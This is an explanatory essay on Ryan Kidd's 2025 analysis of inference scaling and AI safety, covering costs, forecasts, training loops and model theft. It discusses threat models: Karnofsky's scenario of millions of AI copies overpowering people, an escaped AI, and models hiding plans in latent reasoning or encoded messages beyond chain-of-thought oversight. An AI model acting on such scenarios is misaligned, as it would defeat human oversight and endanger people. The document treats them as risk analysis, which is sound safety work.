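# Ryan Kidd on what inference scaling means for AI safety

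## What did Ryan Kidd conclude about inference scaling in January 2025?

Inference scaling, also called test-time compute scaling, improves an AI model's answers by using more computation while it answers. It became prominent in late 2024, when OpenAI presented two models, o1 and o3, whose scores on hard tests rose when they ran for longer. In January 2025 Ryan Kidd, who helps run the AI safety research programme MATS, published *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about what this meant for the risks from advanced AI. Kidd considered seven topics and was mildly encouraged overall, though he retracted one of his arguments within days.

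### How inference scaling works

Developers use computation to train a language model and then to run it. In training, they adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, first until it predicts text well and then until it is useful to people. This takes a huge amount of computation, but only once per model. Running the finished model is called inference. The model produces its answer a fragment of text at a time, which uses computation for every question.

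Until 2024, most of the growth in AI computation was in training. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computation used in the main stage of training grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. By the end of that period, unnamed employees at the leading labs were telling reporters that models much bigger than GPT-4 brought only modest gains.

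OpenAI's o1 uses the extra computation to write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning in words, before giving its final answer. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), this lets the model break a task into parts, notice its own mistakes and change its approach. OpenAI trained o1 to do this productively through reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A longer chain takes more computation to produce and, within limits, leads to a better answer.

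The evidence that caught people's attention was a chart in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1. Its two panels show o1's accuracy, with one attempt per problem, on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Math Olympiad. One panel plots accuracy against the computation OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the computation o1 used while answering. In both panels, the points rise in a nearly straight line.

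The horizontal axis, though, is logarithmic: each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor. If A is accuracy and C is computation, a straight line on such a chart means

A = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where a is the starting score and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Take invented figures: a model gets 20% of the problems right on $1 of computing and gains 15 points with every tenfold increase. Then $10 buys 35%, $100 buys 50%, $1,000 buys 65% and $10,000 buys 80%. The first 15 points cost an extra $9. The last 15 cost an extra $9,000. (The line also has to flatten at some point, since nobody scores above 100%.)

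Ord thought many people had misread the chart for this reason. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he pointed out that the computation needed rises exponentially even when someone just repeats the same basic method. He compared o1's line with results from a different team, who had run ordinary language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Those results also look roughly straight on a logarithmic axis, at least between scores of about 20% and 80%. So we can't tell from the shape of o1's line whether its reasoning beats repeated guessing. Ord guessed that it does, since otherwise it probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop, but he couldn't check because OpenAI had left the numbers off the computation axis.

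The most important question for Kidd's essay is how much training computation a lab can replace with more computation per answer. Ord cites work suggesting that ten times more computation per answer often helps about as much as three to ten times more computation in the main stage of training. According to MIRI, a non-reasoning model would need about ten times the training computation to keep up with a reasoning model of similar scale on certain science and mathematics tests. A lab can therefore reach a given level of ability with a smaller model that works longer on each question. Kidd revisited several familiar worries about AI that depend on how big a model is or how cheaply it runs.

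### The o3 results

Kidd wrote less than four weeks after OpenAI first showed o3, and he took its scores as a sign that the trend was continuing. He listed four:

- a rating of 2727 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, which would have made o3 the 175th best competitor in the world;
- 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours each;
- 88% on GPQA, a test of science knowledge on which he put PhD level at 70%;
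- 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average paid online worker scores 75%.

Frontier models have long since passed all four.

Kidd relied more on the estimated cost of o3's ARC-AGI result, about $3,000 a puzzle, than on any of the scores. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that o3 reached 75.7% within the contest's $10,000 budget and 87.5% in a far more expensive configuration, whose cost OpenAI did not disclose. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, highlighted the figures needed to estimate that cost. The cheaper configuration cost $6,677 for 400 puzzles, or about $17 each, and the expensive one used roughly 172 times as much computation, which implies a little under $2,900 a puzzle. For comparison, Ord said an untrained person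 would do the same puzzle for $3.

Some months later, the ARC Prize Foundation raised its cost estimate to possibly $30,000 a puzzle, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* adds that the o3 OpenAI released was a different model from the preview that had scored 88%. The preview had also had extra training for this particular test and was never run at the same cost as o1, so an unknown part of the jump from o1's 32% came from preparation and spending. Kidd's picture of a very capable and very expensive model was accurate for the preview, if anything too generous, but it may not describe the models people could actually buy as well.

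He expected prices to fall about tenfold each year. He also expected inference scaling to last, citing an Epoch AI analysis that suggested the leading labs would spend similar amounts on training models and on running them. He reasoned that labs would keep investing in inference scaling unless it was close to a hard limit, and that people working on AI safety would have to plan for it.

### Who Kidd is and why he wrote

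MATS is a fellowship that pairs researchers with established mentors in AI safety and security. Fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS has had 631 participants since late 2021, according to its page for applicants, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Kidd had started a physics PhD at the University of Queensland when he co-founded MATS, and he finished it in 2023. He says he was co-executive director of MATS from 2022 to 2026, including when he wrote the essay, and has been chief executive since. MATS also lists him as its president.

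Kidd said at the end of the essay that he had written it quickly to fill a gap in the MATS curriculum. He described himself as "far from an expert" on any of the essay's topics and asked for substantial feedback, which he soon got. The essay was online by 16 January 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted a comment on it by the pseudonymous writer gwern, who thought labs would use a model like o1 largely to produce training data for the next one.

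It is best read as a first attempt to sort the issues, written in a hurry by someone who knows the field well. Kidd covered most of the seven topics in a paragraph or two, and said so where he had no view of his own.

### The seven conclusions

Much of the essay turns on one comparison. Kidd imagined two future models of equal ability, which he called "o5" and "GPT-6". Both names were placeholders. GPT-6 owes its ability to sheer size and a very large training run; o5 is smaller and makes up the difference by reasoning for longer. He then asked which of them would be the more dangerous one to have in the world. His conclusions were these:

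1. Forecasts of when AI will match people across the board were largely unchanged, though perhaps a year closer. Kidd deferred to public forecasting sites here and treated the effect as close to neutral.
2. There would be less of a deployment overhang, the situation in which a developer finishes an expensive training run and can at once run the model cheaply in enormous numbers. Kidd expected frontier models to cost about a thousand times more to run than people had assumed. He counted this as good, since it lowers the near-term risk from AI that overwhelms people through speed or numbers, but it left him slightly more worried about AI that is simply cleverer.
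3. Human overseers would get more from reading a model's chain of thought, because more of the reasoning would be there to read. Kidd called this "great for AI safety", provided that developers ban latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps stay in the model's internal numbers and never become words.
4. Smaller models would be easier to steal, but a thief would struggle to pay for running them. On balance Kidd thought this good. Fewer groups could use a stolen model at full strength, which eases what he called the unilateralist's curse: the more actors can each take a harmful action alone, the likelier it is that one of them will.
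5. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model's network, might become easier with smaller models or might become harder. Kidd left this one open.
6. Models might go through more reinforcement learning, which on its own would be somewhat worrying. Kidd expected it to be mostly process-based supervision, meaning that developers reward the steps a model takes and not only the result it reaches. He thought that safer, and at first he called the whole development weakly good news.
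7. US export controls on chips would probably have to adapt, because the best hardware for running models may differ from the best hardware for training them. Kidd presented this as a job for policymakers and did not call it good or bad.

Kidd was revising existing risk estimates, most of them slightly, in light of one technical change. He mentioned two questions that deserved more study, the effect on interpretability and the limits on how much a model could plan in secret by hiding messages in its own reasoning, but he set out no research agenda and proposed no change in MATS's strategy. Ord's governance essay, published a month later, was a similar exercise on a larger scale. Ord also concluded that heavy use of inference would reduce the immediate impact of the first human-level systems and make stolen weights less valuable, but he distinguished two cases that Kidd had treated as one.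 Those conclusions follow if labs use the extra computation to answer customers, but Ord found the effects much harder to predict if labs use it internally to train better models.

Kidd changed his mind about reinforcement learning after a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. He added a note that he no longer believed that training chains of thought with reinforcement learning "straightforwardly amounts to process-based supervision". He also wrote that more of this training would be bad for safety. He must have added the note quickly, because an early copy of *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* includes it but lacks the additions that gwern made to his own comment on 21 January.

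He left the rest of the essay unchanged. The summary near the top still includes the claim that the extra reinforcement learning will be largely process-based "and thus probably safer", so anyone who stops there won't learn that Kidd had dropped this view. The closing verdict is also the same, even though one favourable item had become unfavourable. Kidd never said how much weight he gave each topic, so readers can't tell whether he reconsidered the verdict and reached the same answer or just didn't go back to it.

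Kidd concluded that inference scaling is "weakly positive for AI safety", "conditional on negligible effects on AGI timelines". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people in all areas. The condition is awkward because the first item on his list is that AGI "might be a year closer", and he did not say whether a year counts as negligible.

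## Did inference scaling bring human-level AI closer?

Kidd's case that timelines had barely moved rests on two public forecasts of when AGI will arrive. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, the expected date for "Strong AGI" moved about a year earlier after o3, to mid-2031. On the prediction market Manifold, it moved from 2030 to 2029. Neither change was unusual, because the Metaculus date had ranged between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023 and Manifold's had also fluctuated. Kidd suggested that forecasters had perhaps already accounted for inference scaling, since chain of thought was not new, even with reinforcement learning added.

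The forecast would have stayed steady whether the forecasters had anticipated o3 or had failed to grasp what it meant. Kidd gave no reason to prefer the first explanation.

Several people discussed this in the comments on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. One advised readers not to change their minds much because of the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and to watch individuals with a record of thinking about AGI. The commenter linked to Ajeya Cotra's predictions from before and after o3, and also cited the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had made similar updates. Somebody else asked why forecasting sites should be worse guides, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, could beat intelligence analysts. Another commenter disputed that reading of the research. Yet another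 argued that AGI is a special case because most forecasters have no detailed idea of how anyone would build it, so a single expert who does is worth more than all of them.

That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so the expert's detailed idea is untested too. A different commenter gave an actual reason to shorten timelines at least somewhat. Earlier projections had assumed that training would continue to scale, plus some unknown chance of other improvements, and one of those improvements had now arrived.

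### Models that train their successors

Kidd treated inference mostly as the cost of getting answers out of a finished model. The comment by gwern that Willison quoted was about a different use for it. If a lab uses a model like o1 to make training data, gwern argued, money spent on inference can produce lasting improvements. The process would go like this:

1. The lab gives the model hard problems and lets it work on each for a long time. Most attempts fail, but some reach the right answer.
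2. The lab keeps the successful transcripts and cuts out the dead ends.
3. It trains the next model on the cleaned-up reasoning. The new model has better intuitions about which steps to try, so it finds the same answers with less searching.
4. The lab lets the new model search at length on harder problems, and the cycle starts again.

The data are valuable because even a fairly short search, if effective, can match the performance of a model hundreds or thousands of times larger, so the lab is in effect training on the output of a model it doesn't have yet.

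gwern's precedent was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests promising moves and a search procedure that looks ahead from them. The search finds better moves than the network would have picked alone, the network learns to imitate those choices, and the next search starts from better suggestions. By the end, according to gwern, the network plays Go at around professional strength with no search at all, and a little search makes it superhuman. The comparison was not new. *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, an earlier LessWrong post, had raised the possibility that someone might combine o1's long reasoning with AlphaZero's ability to improve from computation alone. In that case, openly downloadable models that seemed harmless might not stay so.

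Gwern expected that searching for longer with the same model would raise scores quickly and then level off, and he pointed to Andy Jones's 2021 experiments with board games. If a chess position offers 30 legal moves, each additional move of lookahead for both sides multiplies the number of positions by 30 × 30, or 900. Decades ago, computers could already search more positions than grandmasters, but that didn't solve chess, because the hard part is knowing which positions are worth examining. Beyond a certain point, a lab needs a better model to guide the search.

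If gwern was right, a lab might gain more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, and outsiders might never see the intermediate versions. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, later listed two consequences of labs using inference during training, which were less transparency about the best models and possibly less time until AGI.

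Some readers took the comment as a claim that OpenAI was close to AGI. In an edit, gwern replied that he did not think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to. He said he was trying to work out why people at the company sounded so confident. Until a model trained this way transferred its skill to very different tasks, he wrote, the method might turn out to be "one weird trick" that raised benchmark scores once before progress returned to normal.

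### Where the feedback comes from

The loop depends on the lab knowing, in step 1, which attempts succeeded. In Go, the rules determine who won. Elsewhere the lab needs a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct. Programmers can run code against tests, and proof checkers such as Lean can confirm a formal proof line by line. One commenter asked what could verify a book summary, or even a proof in ordinary English. Without a reliable check, a model might think for an hour and end up with a worse answer than its first guess.

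Other commenters suggested having a second model score each step of the reasoning, or having a judge rate a summary by how well someone could reconstruct the book from it. The sceptic replied that a model trained this way can't get beyond the judge's own knowledge. Some checks are also slow. Hundreds of predictions a day don't help a biology lab much if each one takes months to test.

Even in mathematics, the checking seemed loose at the time. One commenter reported that o1 had got the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every question of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Someone replied that loose checking can make sense early in training. If only one attempt in a thousand reaches the right answer, also requiring a flawless formal proof may leave no successful attempts to learn from. The lab could accept any route to the answer at first and tighten the standard later.

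The sceptic suspected that people were still writing most of the problems and answers. In that case, progress would stop somewhere beyond the hardest problems people could mark. The sceptic gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If it was a thousand times harder than anything humans could annotate, this type of training would "never solve Riemann no matter how you scale".

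An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived in November 2026, but it doesn't settle the argument, because the comment was a conditional claim about one kind of training. A system that learns from a proof checker can practise on statements nobody has proved, since the checker will accept or reject each attempt. If the November system learned that way, the commenter was right about the limits of human marking but wrong to think labs were stuck with it. If it learned mainly from human answers, either its skill generalised much further than the commenter expected or the problem was never so far beyond those answers. In both cases, the success came in mathematics, where checking works best, so it is weak evidence about book summaries or biology.

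Some evidence suggests that the gains have been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared progress before and after reasoning models appeared. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it used. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, where a single straight trend fitted best. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to produce working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning hadn't concentrated on such settings. The verifier objection would predict this result, though one benchmark is limited evidence.

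The objection also matters less for timelines than it seems. Some commenters who expected gains only in mathematics and code still thought those gains would be a huge development, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and code. A model that was very bad at booking flights could still help a lab find a new training method.

### The price of more reinforcement learning

Ord raised a different problem, that the training might work but soon become absurdly expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from November 2025, he went back to the two panels of the o1 chart. He had since found a version with relative figures on the computation axes, which confirmed that each panel covers about a hundredfold range of computation.

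On the inference panel, a hundred times more computation took o1 from roughly 20% to 80% on the AIME, about 30 points for each tenfold increase. On the reinforcement learning panel, a hundredfold increase took it from about 33% to 66%, or some 16 points per tenfold. Ord treated the second slope as half the first. Each tenfold step in inference is then worth two tenfold steps in reinforcement learning, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more RL computation. (His rounded percentages, taken literally, give a factor nearer 4,300. Small differences in slope matter a lot on a logarithmic scale.)

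He checked this estimate in two ways. In a chart from the launch of o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL computation took OpenAI's models from about 26% to 88% on another version of the AIME, which fits the estimate well. Also, o3, which had about ten times as much RL as o1, needed roughly a third as many tokens, or fragments of text, to reach the same score. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests, although Ord only assumed that its RL had increased another tenfold.

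Even with such poor returns, scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first, because labs had spent so little on it. In Ord's illustration, o1's reinforcement learning cost 1% as much as pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and o3's cost 10% as much, so the tenfold increase raised the total training bill by less than a tenth. Once a lab spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, which xAI suggested it had done with Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total bill by 5.5. Ord estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more computation for reinforcement learning. He expected perhaps one or two more cheap improvements after GPT-5. After that, labs would mostly be buying longer thinking time, and might be losing the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence.

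The 10,000 figure deserves less confidence than the direction of the argument. Ord had training curves from only one company, on versions of one mathematics exam. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) called the data thin and argued that reinforcement learning (RL) methods had probably improved since o3. It cited an experiment in which one method's slope was more than twice another's, though at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

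Epoch AI agreed that most of the benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning. But it added that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of reasoning. For those tasks, the gain from reinforcement learning can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of extra reasoning.

Ord's estimate covers the return on additional reinforcement learning for a given line of models, so it doesn't directly measure gwern's loop either. A lab could also include the successful transcripts in the pretraining data for a new, larger model, as one commenter under Kidd's essay suggested. Whether that is worthwhile depends on pretraining, which Ord described as stalled.

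### Pretraining in 2026

A year later, it no longer was. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and Σ sums over all the tokens. A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the figure does not depend on reinforcement learning. It is useful here because it leaves out most of what made o1 different.

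The evaluation organisation METR soon analysed the record, which covers 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, so one year brought as much improvement as seven had before. (This is the same Ajeya Cotra whose views the commenter had recommended over Metaculus.)

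The flat part of the curve supports Ord's account of the earlier years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later training and the move to reasoning models. Lorica (2026) makes an even closer comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. This is the best evidence that the change Kidd was writing about sped up progress, though it doesn't separate the effect of better training from that of longer thinking.

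The steep part counts against Ord's forecast. He expected labs to run short of ways to turn computation into intelligence, but within months OpenAI's pretraining was improving faster than at any time in the record. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that pretraining had not plateaued. Better pretraining may also deserve part of the credit that people give to reasoning for recent mathematics, since Pachocki wrote that groundbreaking results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4.

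Ord suspected that the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase considered that possible but unlikely. It also noted that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens along the way.

If the acceleration is real, there are at least two explanations, with very different consequences for timelines. AI may have begun to speed up AI research, as the commenters who cared about code and mathematics had expected. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents as accelerating the company's research, though unevenly. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. gw didn't claim to know this was true, but considered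 it the default explanation. gwern's loop could also produce a similar bend in the loss curve if transcripts from reasoning models make better pretraining data, and we can't tell from the curve which of these happened.

Another pattern suggests caution about the idea that AI is speeding up its own development. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at a combined index of benchmark scores. The best models' rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, which people had attributed to coding agents. nostalgebraist asked why this couldn't be the same one-off gain from training models to reason, reaching Anthropic a year later.

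Google DeepMind's statements differ on how much AI is speeding up its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that the lab had found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The October statement deserves more weight for the period it covers because it came with measurements, but the situation may have changed in the weeks after it.

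### Forecasts since Kidd's essay

The public forecast that Kidd relied on moved the other way. In an interview published in January 2026, he cited a Metaculus median of mid-2033, two years later than the figure in his essay. The one-year drop that o3 seemed to have caused was therefore reversed within about twelve months, and the new date was at the late end of the range Metaculus had covered since 2023. This reversal fits Kidd's suspicion that the original move was mostly noise. The new forecast also came before the pretraining gains of 2026.

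The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates when it polled experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming the milestone comes this century. But Metaculus asks when a single system will pass a fixed list of tests, while the institute asked when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which includes a great deal of work that nobody knows how to check automatically.

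## Do high running costs limit what AI systems, thieves and rival states can do?

Kidd's argument about the deployment overhang was a reply to a scenario that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky argued that AI systems with only ordinary human abilities could overpower people if enough of these systems worked together.

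He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. Then

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

A lab could therefore use the same amount of computation again to run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could also find ways to run themselves more cheaply, so Karnofsky thought there could soon be billions of them.

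Kidd found this much less plausible if the first such systems cost as much to run as o3, at about $3,000 a task. He described the change using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, a collective one consists of many lesser minds working together, and a qualitative one is cleverer than any person. Kidd became less worried about the first two, which need a lot of cheap computation. He became slightly more worried about the third but didn't say why, presumably because long reasoning turns a given budget into fewer but better answers.

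### From 300 million copies to 300,000

Kidd's essay contains the figures needed to estimate the delay, though he doesn't do the calculation himself. If running costs are 1,000 times higher than expected, a lab that could have run 300 million copies can run only 300,000. If costs then fall tenfold a year, the lab can run 3 million copies after one year, 30 million after two and 300 million after three. On these figures, expensive inference delays Karnofsky's scenario by three years but doesn't prevent it.

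The calculation assumes that the lab has as much computation as before, although inference scaling is supposed to let it train with less. It also assumes that every task needs the extra reasoning, when a lab could save it for the hard ones. And it treats falling prices as a sign that the same work needs less computation, but prices can also fall because a company accepts a smaller profit, which doesn't let its chips run any more copies.

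One commenter replied that a leading lab could still run a large number of very fast AIs by switching its computers from development to inference. A terrorist group or an escaped AI might not have enough computing power for that, but this commenter had always been more worried about the labs and major governments. Karnofsky's calculation already includes the switch, so the division by 1,000 still applies. But the commenter is right that the lab could still run a large number of AIs. A thousandth of Karnofsky's population is still more than Google's entire staff, and a lab could put all of them to work on AI research.

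### What o3's price paid for

Another commenter questioned whether the two situations were different, since running a huge number of copies in parallel is also a way of scaling inference. The o3 results support this point. According to ARC Prize, the cheaper configuration made six attempts at each puzzle and the expensive one made 1,024, with both using about 56,000 tokens per attempt.

The famous price per puzzle covered 1,024 attempts, each costing about $4.50 at ARC Prize's current estimate of $4,560 a puzzle. The first six attempts per puzzle were enough to score 75.7%, and the other 1,018 raised the score by 12 points. This is good evidence that the last few points were expensive, but it doesn't show that a single capable AI worker costs a thousand times more than Karnofsky assumed.

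ARC Prize based its earlier estimate of up to $30,000 per puzzle on the prices of a different model, o1-pro, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which lowered the estimate to $4,560. Both estimates are for the same output of 5.7 billion tokens across 100 puzzles.

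The o3 that customers could buy scored only 41% at its low setting, The Decoder reported, compared with 76% for the cheaper preview configuration.

### Running costs in 2026

Comparable scores soon became far cheaper to achieve. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field up to February 2026. Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes ARC Prize's figures for a Google model. The cheapest result here is from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026).

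| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

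From the first row to the last, the price fell by a factor of about 228,000 in 19 months. Kidd's rate, a tenfold fall each year, would have given a factor of about 40. His rate was also cautious compared with Epoch AI's 2025 data on inference prices, in which the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

Token counts and prices give a rough idea of how much of this saving was in computation. DeepSeek charges $0.27 per million output tokens, according to *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (Willison, 2026). At that price, two cents buys roughly 74,000 tokens, while the expensive o3 run used 57 million per puzzle. The cheaper run therefore used about 770 times fewer tokens, and the price per token was about 300 times lower.

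The first factor is a real saving, and one of Kidd's commenters had predicted it. The commenter wrote that a person thinking aloud would solve these puzzles in less than a thousandth of the words, so there had to be a lot of room for improvement. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the earlier fall, from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, to fewer parallel attempts rather than better reasoning methods. The distinction hardly matters for counting how many copies of a system a lab can run, because running fewer attempts also frees chips for other work.

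The price per token is harder to interpret. DeepSeek's model is probably much smaller than o3, but the o3 figure also includes whatever profit OpenAI makes on o3-pro. Joos (2026) reports in *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna* that OpenAI had cut the price of one of its budget models by 80%, and that much of DeepSeek's remaining advantage came from a larger discount on text its servers had already processed. We can't infer from the price cut or the discount how many copies a given set of chips can run.

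Even without cheaper tokens, the reduction in text nearly offsets Kidd's factor of 1,000, and it happened in about half the time his rate implied. But this result comes from a single, old benchmark, and Vahdati and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of training aimed at the benchmark.

Frontier results are still expensive. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one run cost $26,000 and scored 62.7%. Another cost $19,000 and scored 99.9%, because its setup let the model keep and reuse its earlier reasoning. The first system to do something new may well be expensive, as Kidd expected, but costs seem to fall soon afterwards.

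In his governance essay for Forethought, Ord suggested that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. He hoped this would give researchers time to study the systems, and show them to world leaders, before they transformed the economy. On ARC-AGI-1, where ARC Prize puts the cost of a human solver at about $5 a puzzle, that period began with o3 in December 2024 and had ended by February 2026. Fourteen months is enough time for some safety research, but not much for a new law or treaty.

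### Answers for customers or training for successors

All of this concerns what Ord calls inference at deployment, where labs use the extra computation to answer users' questions. His estimate for this case resembles Kidd's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. Ord reasoned that if each answer takes 100 times more computation, the new model can take on only 1% as many tasks on its first day.

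If labs use inference from costly models mainly to train cheap successors, as gwern expected, they pay for the extra computation during training, and the resulting model can be cheap to run. The overhang then returns, as does the value of stealing the weights, since the thief gets the benefit of the reasoning without paying for it. Kidd's arguments about swarms of AIs, thieves and the unilateralist's curse all depend on most of the extra computation going into deployment. Labs don't publish the split, but the rapid fall in running costs is what one would expect if much of that computation goes into training.

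The distinction also matters for regulation. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ord estimated that a tenfold increase in reasoning improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times more reasoning would therefore perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷, while staying under the threshold. Regulators could count the reasoning too, but then the same model would be classed as dangerous or harmless depending on how someone used it. If a lab used the inference during training, the total would pass the threshold, but according to Ord the Act requires oversight only once the lab deploys the model. He therefore favoured making labs disclose what their best internal models can do.

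### Is a smaller model worth stealing?

Kidd weighs how easy a smaller model is to steal against how expensive it is to run. One proposed defence against theft is an upload limit, a cap on how much data can leave the data centre where a lab stores its weights. If a thief can take 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte model takes 100 days to steal, which gives the lab time to notice. A smaller model takes less time.

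By Ord's rule-of-thumb estimate of 0.7, 1,000 times more reasoning is worth about 125 times more training. Labs usually use extra training computation to increase model size and data by the same factor, so Kidd's imaginary GPT-6 would have about 11 times as many weights as o5. The thief would need nine days to steal o5, not 100. But GPT-6 would also cost about 11 times more to run per token, so an answer from o5 would cost roughly 90 times as much as one from GPT-6. The protection is therefore about a tenth of what the figure of 1,000 suggests.

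It is hard to say whether frontier models did become smaller, because the leading labs don't publish model sizes. A commenter under Kidd's essay thought the age of trillion-parameter models (those with a trillion weights) was very likely over. Vahdati and colleagues use community estimates that still put leading systems at around that size.

Some open models are better documented, and they suggest a problem with the trade-off itself. Kidd had assumed that a small, capable model would be expensive to run, but DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 beats the expensive o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 for two cents a puzzle. It is a 167-gigabyte download, according to Willison, so it would fit on a cheap portable drive. The model has 284 billion weights but uses only 13 billion for any one token (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The total determines how long it takes to copy, while the weights in use largely determine the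 computation per token.

He was on firmer ground in saying that cost reduces the number of people who can misuse a model at scale. If n groups could each cause a disaster, and each has an independent probability p of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each group has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten groups and about 95% with 300. Keeping most of the 300 from running the model therefore greatly reduces the risk, which is why Kidd thought high costs would ease the unilateralist's curse.

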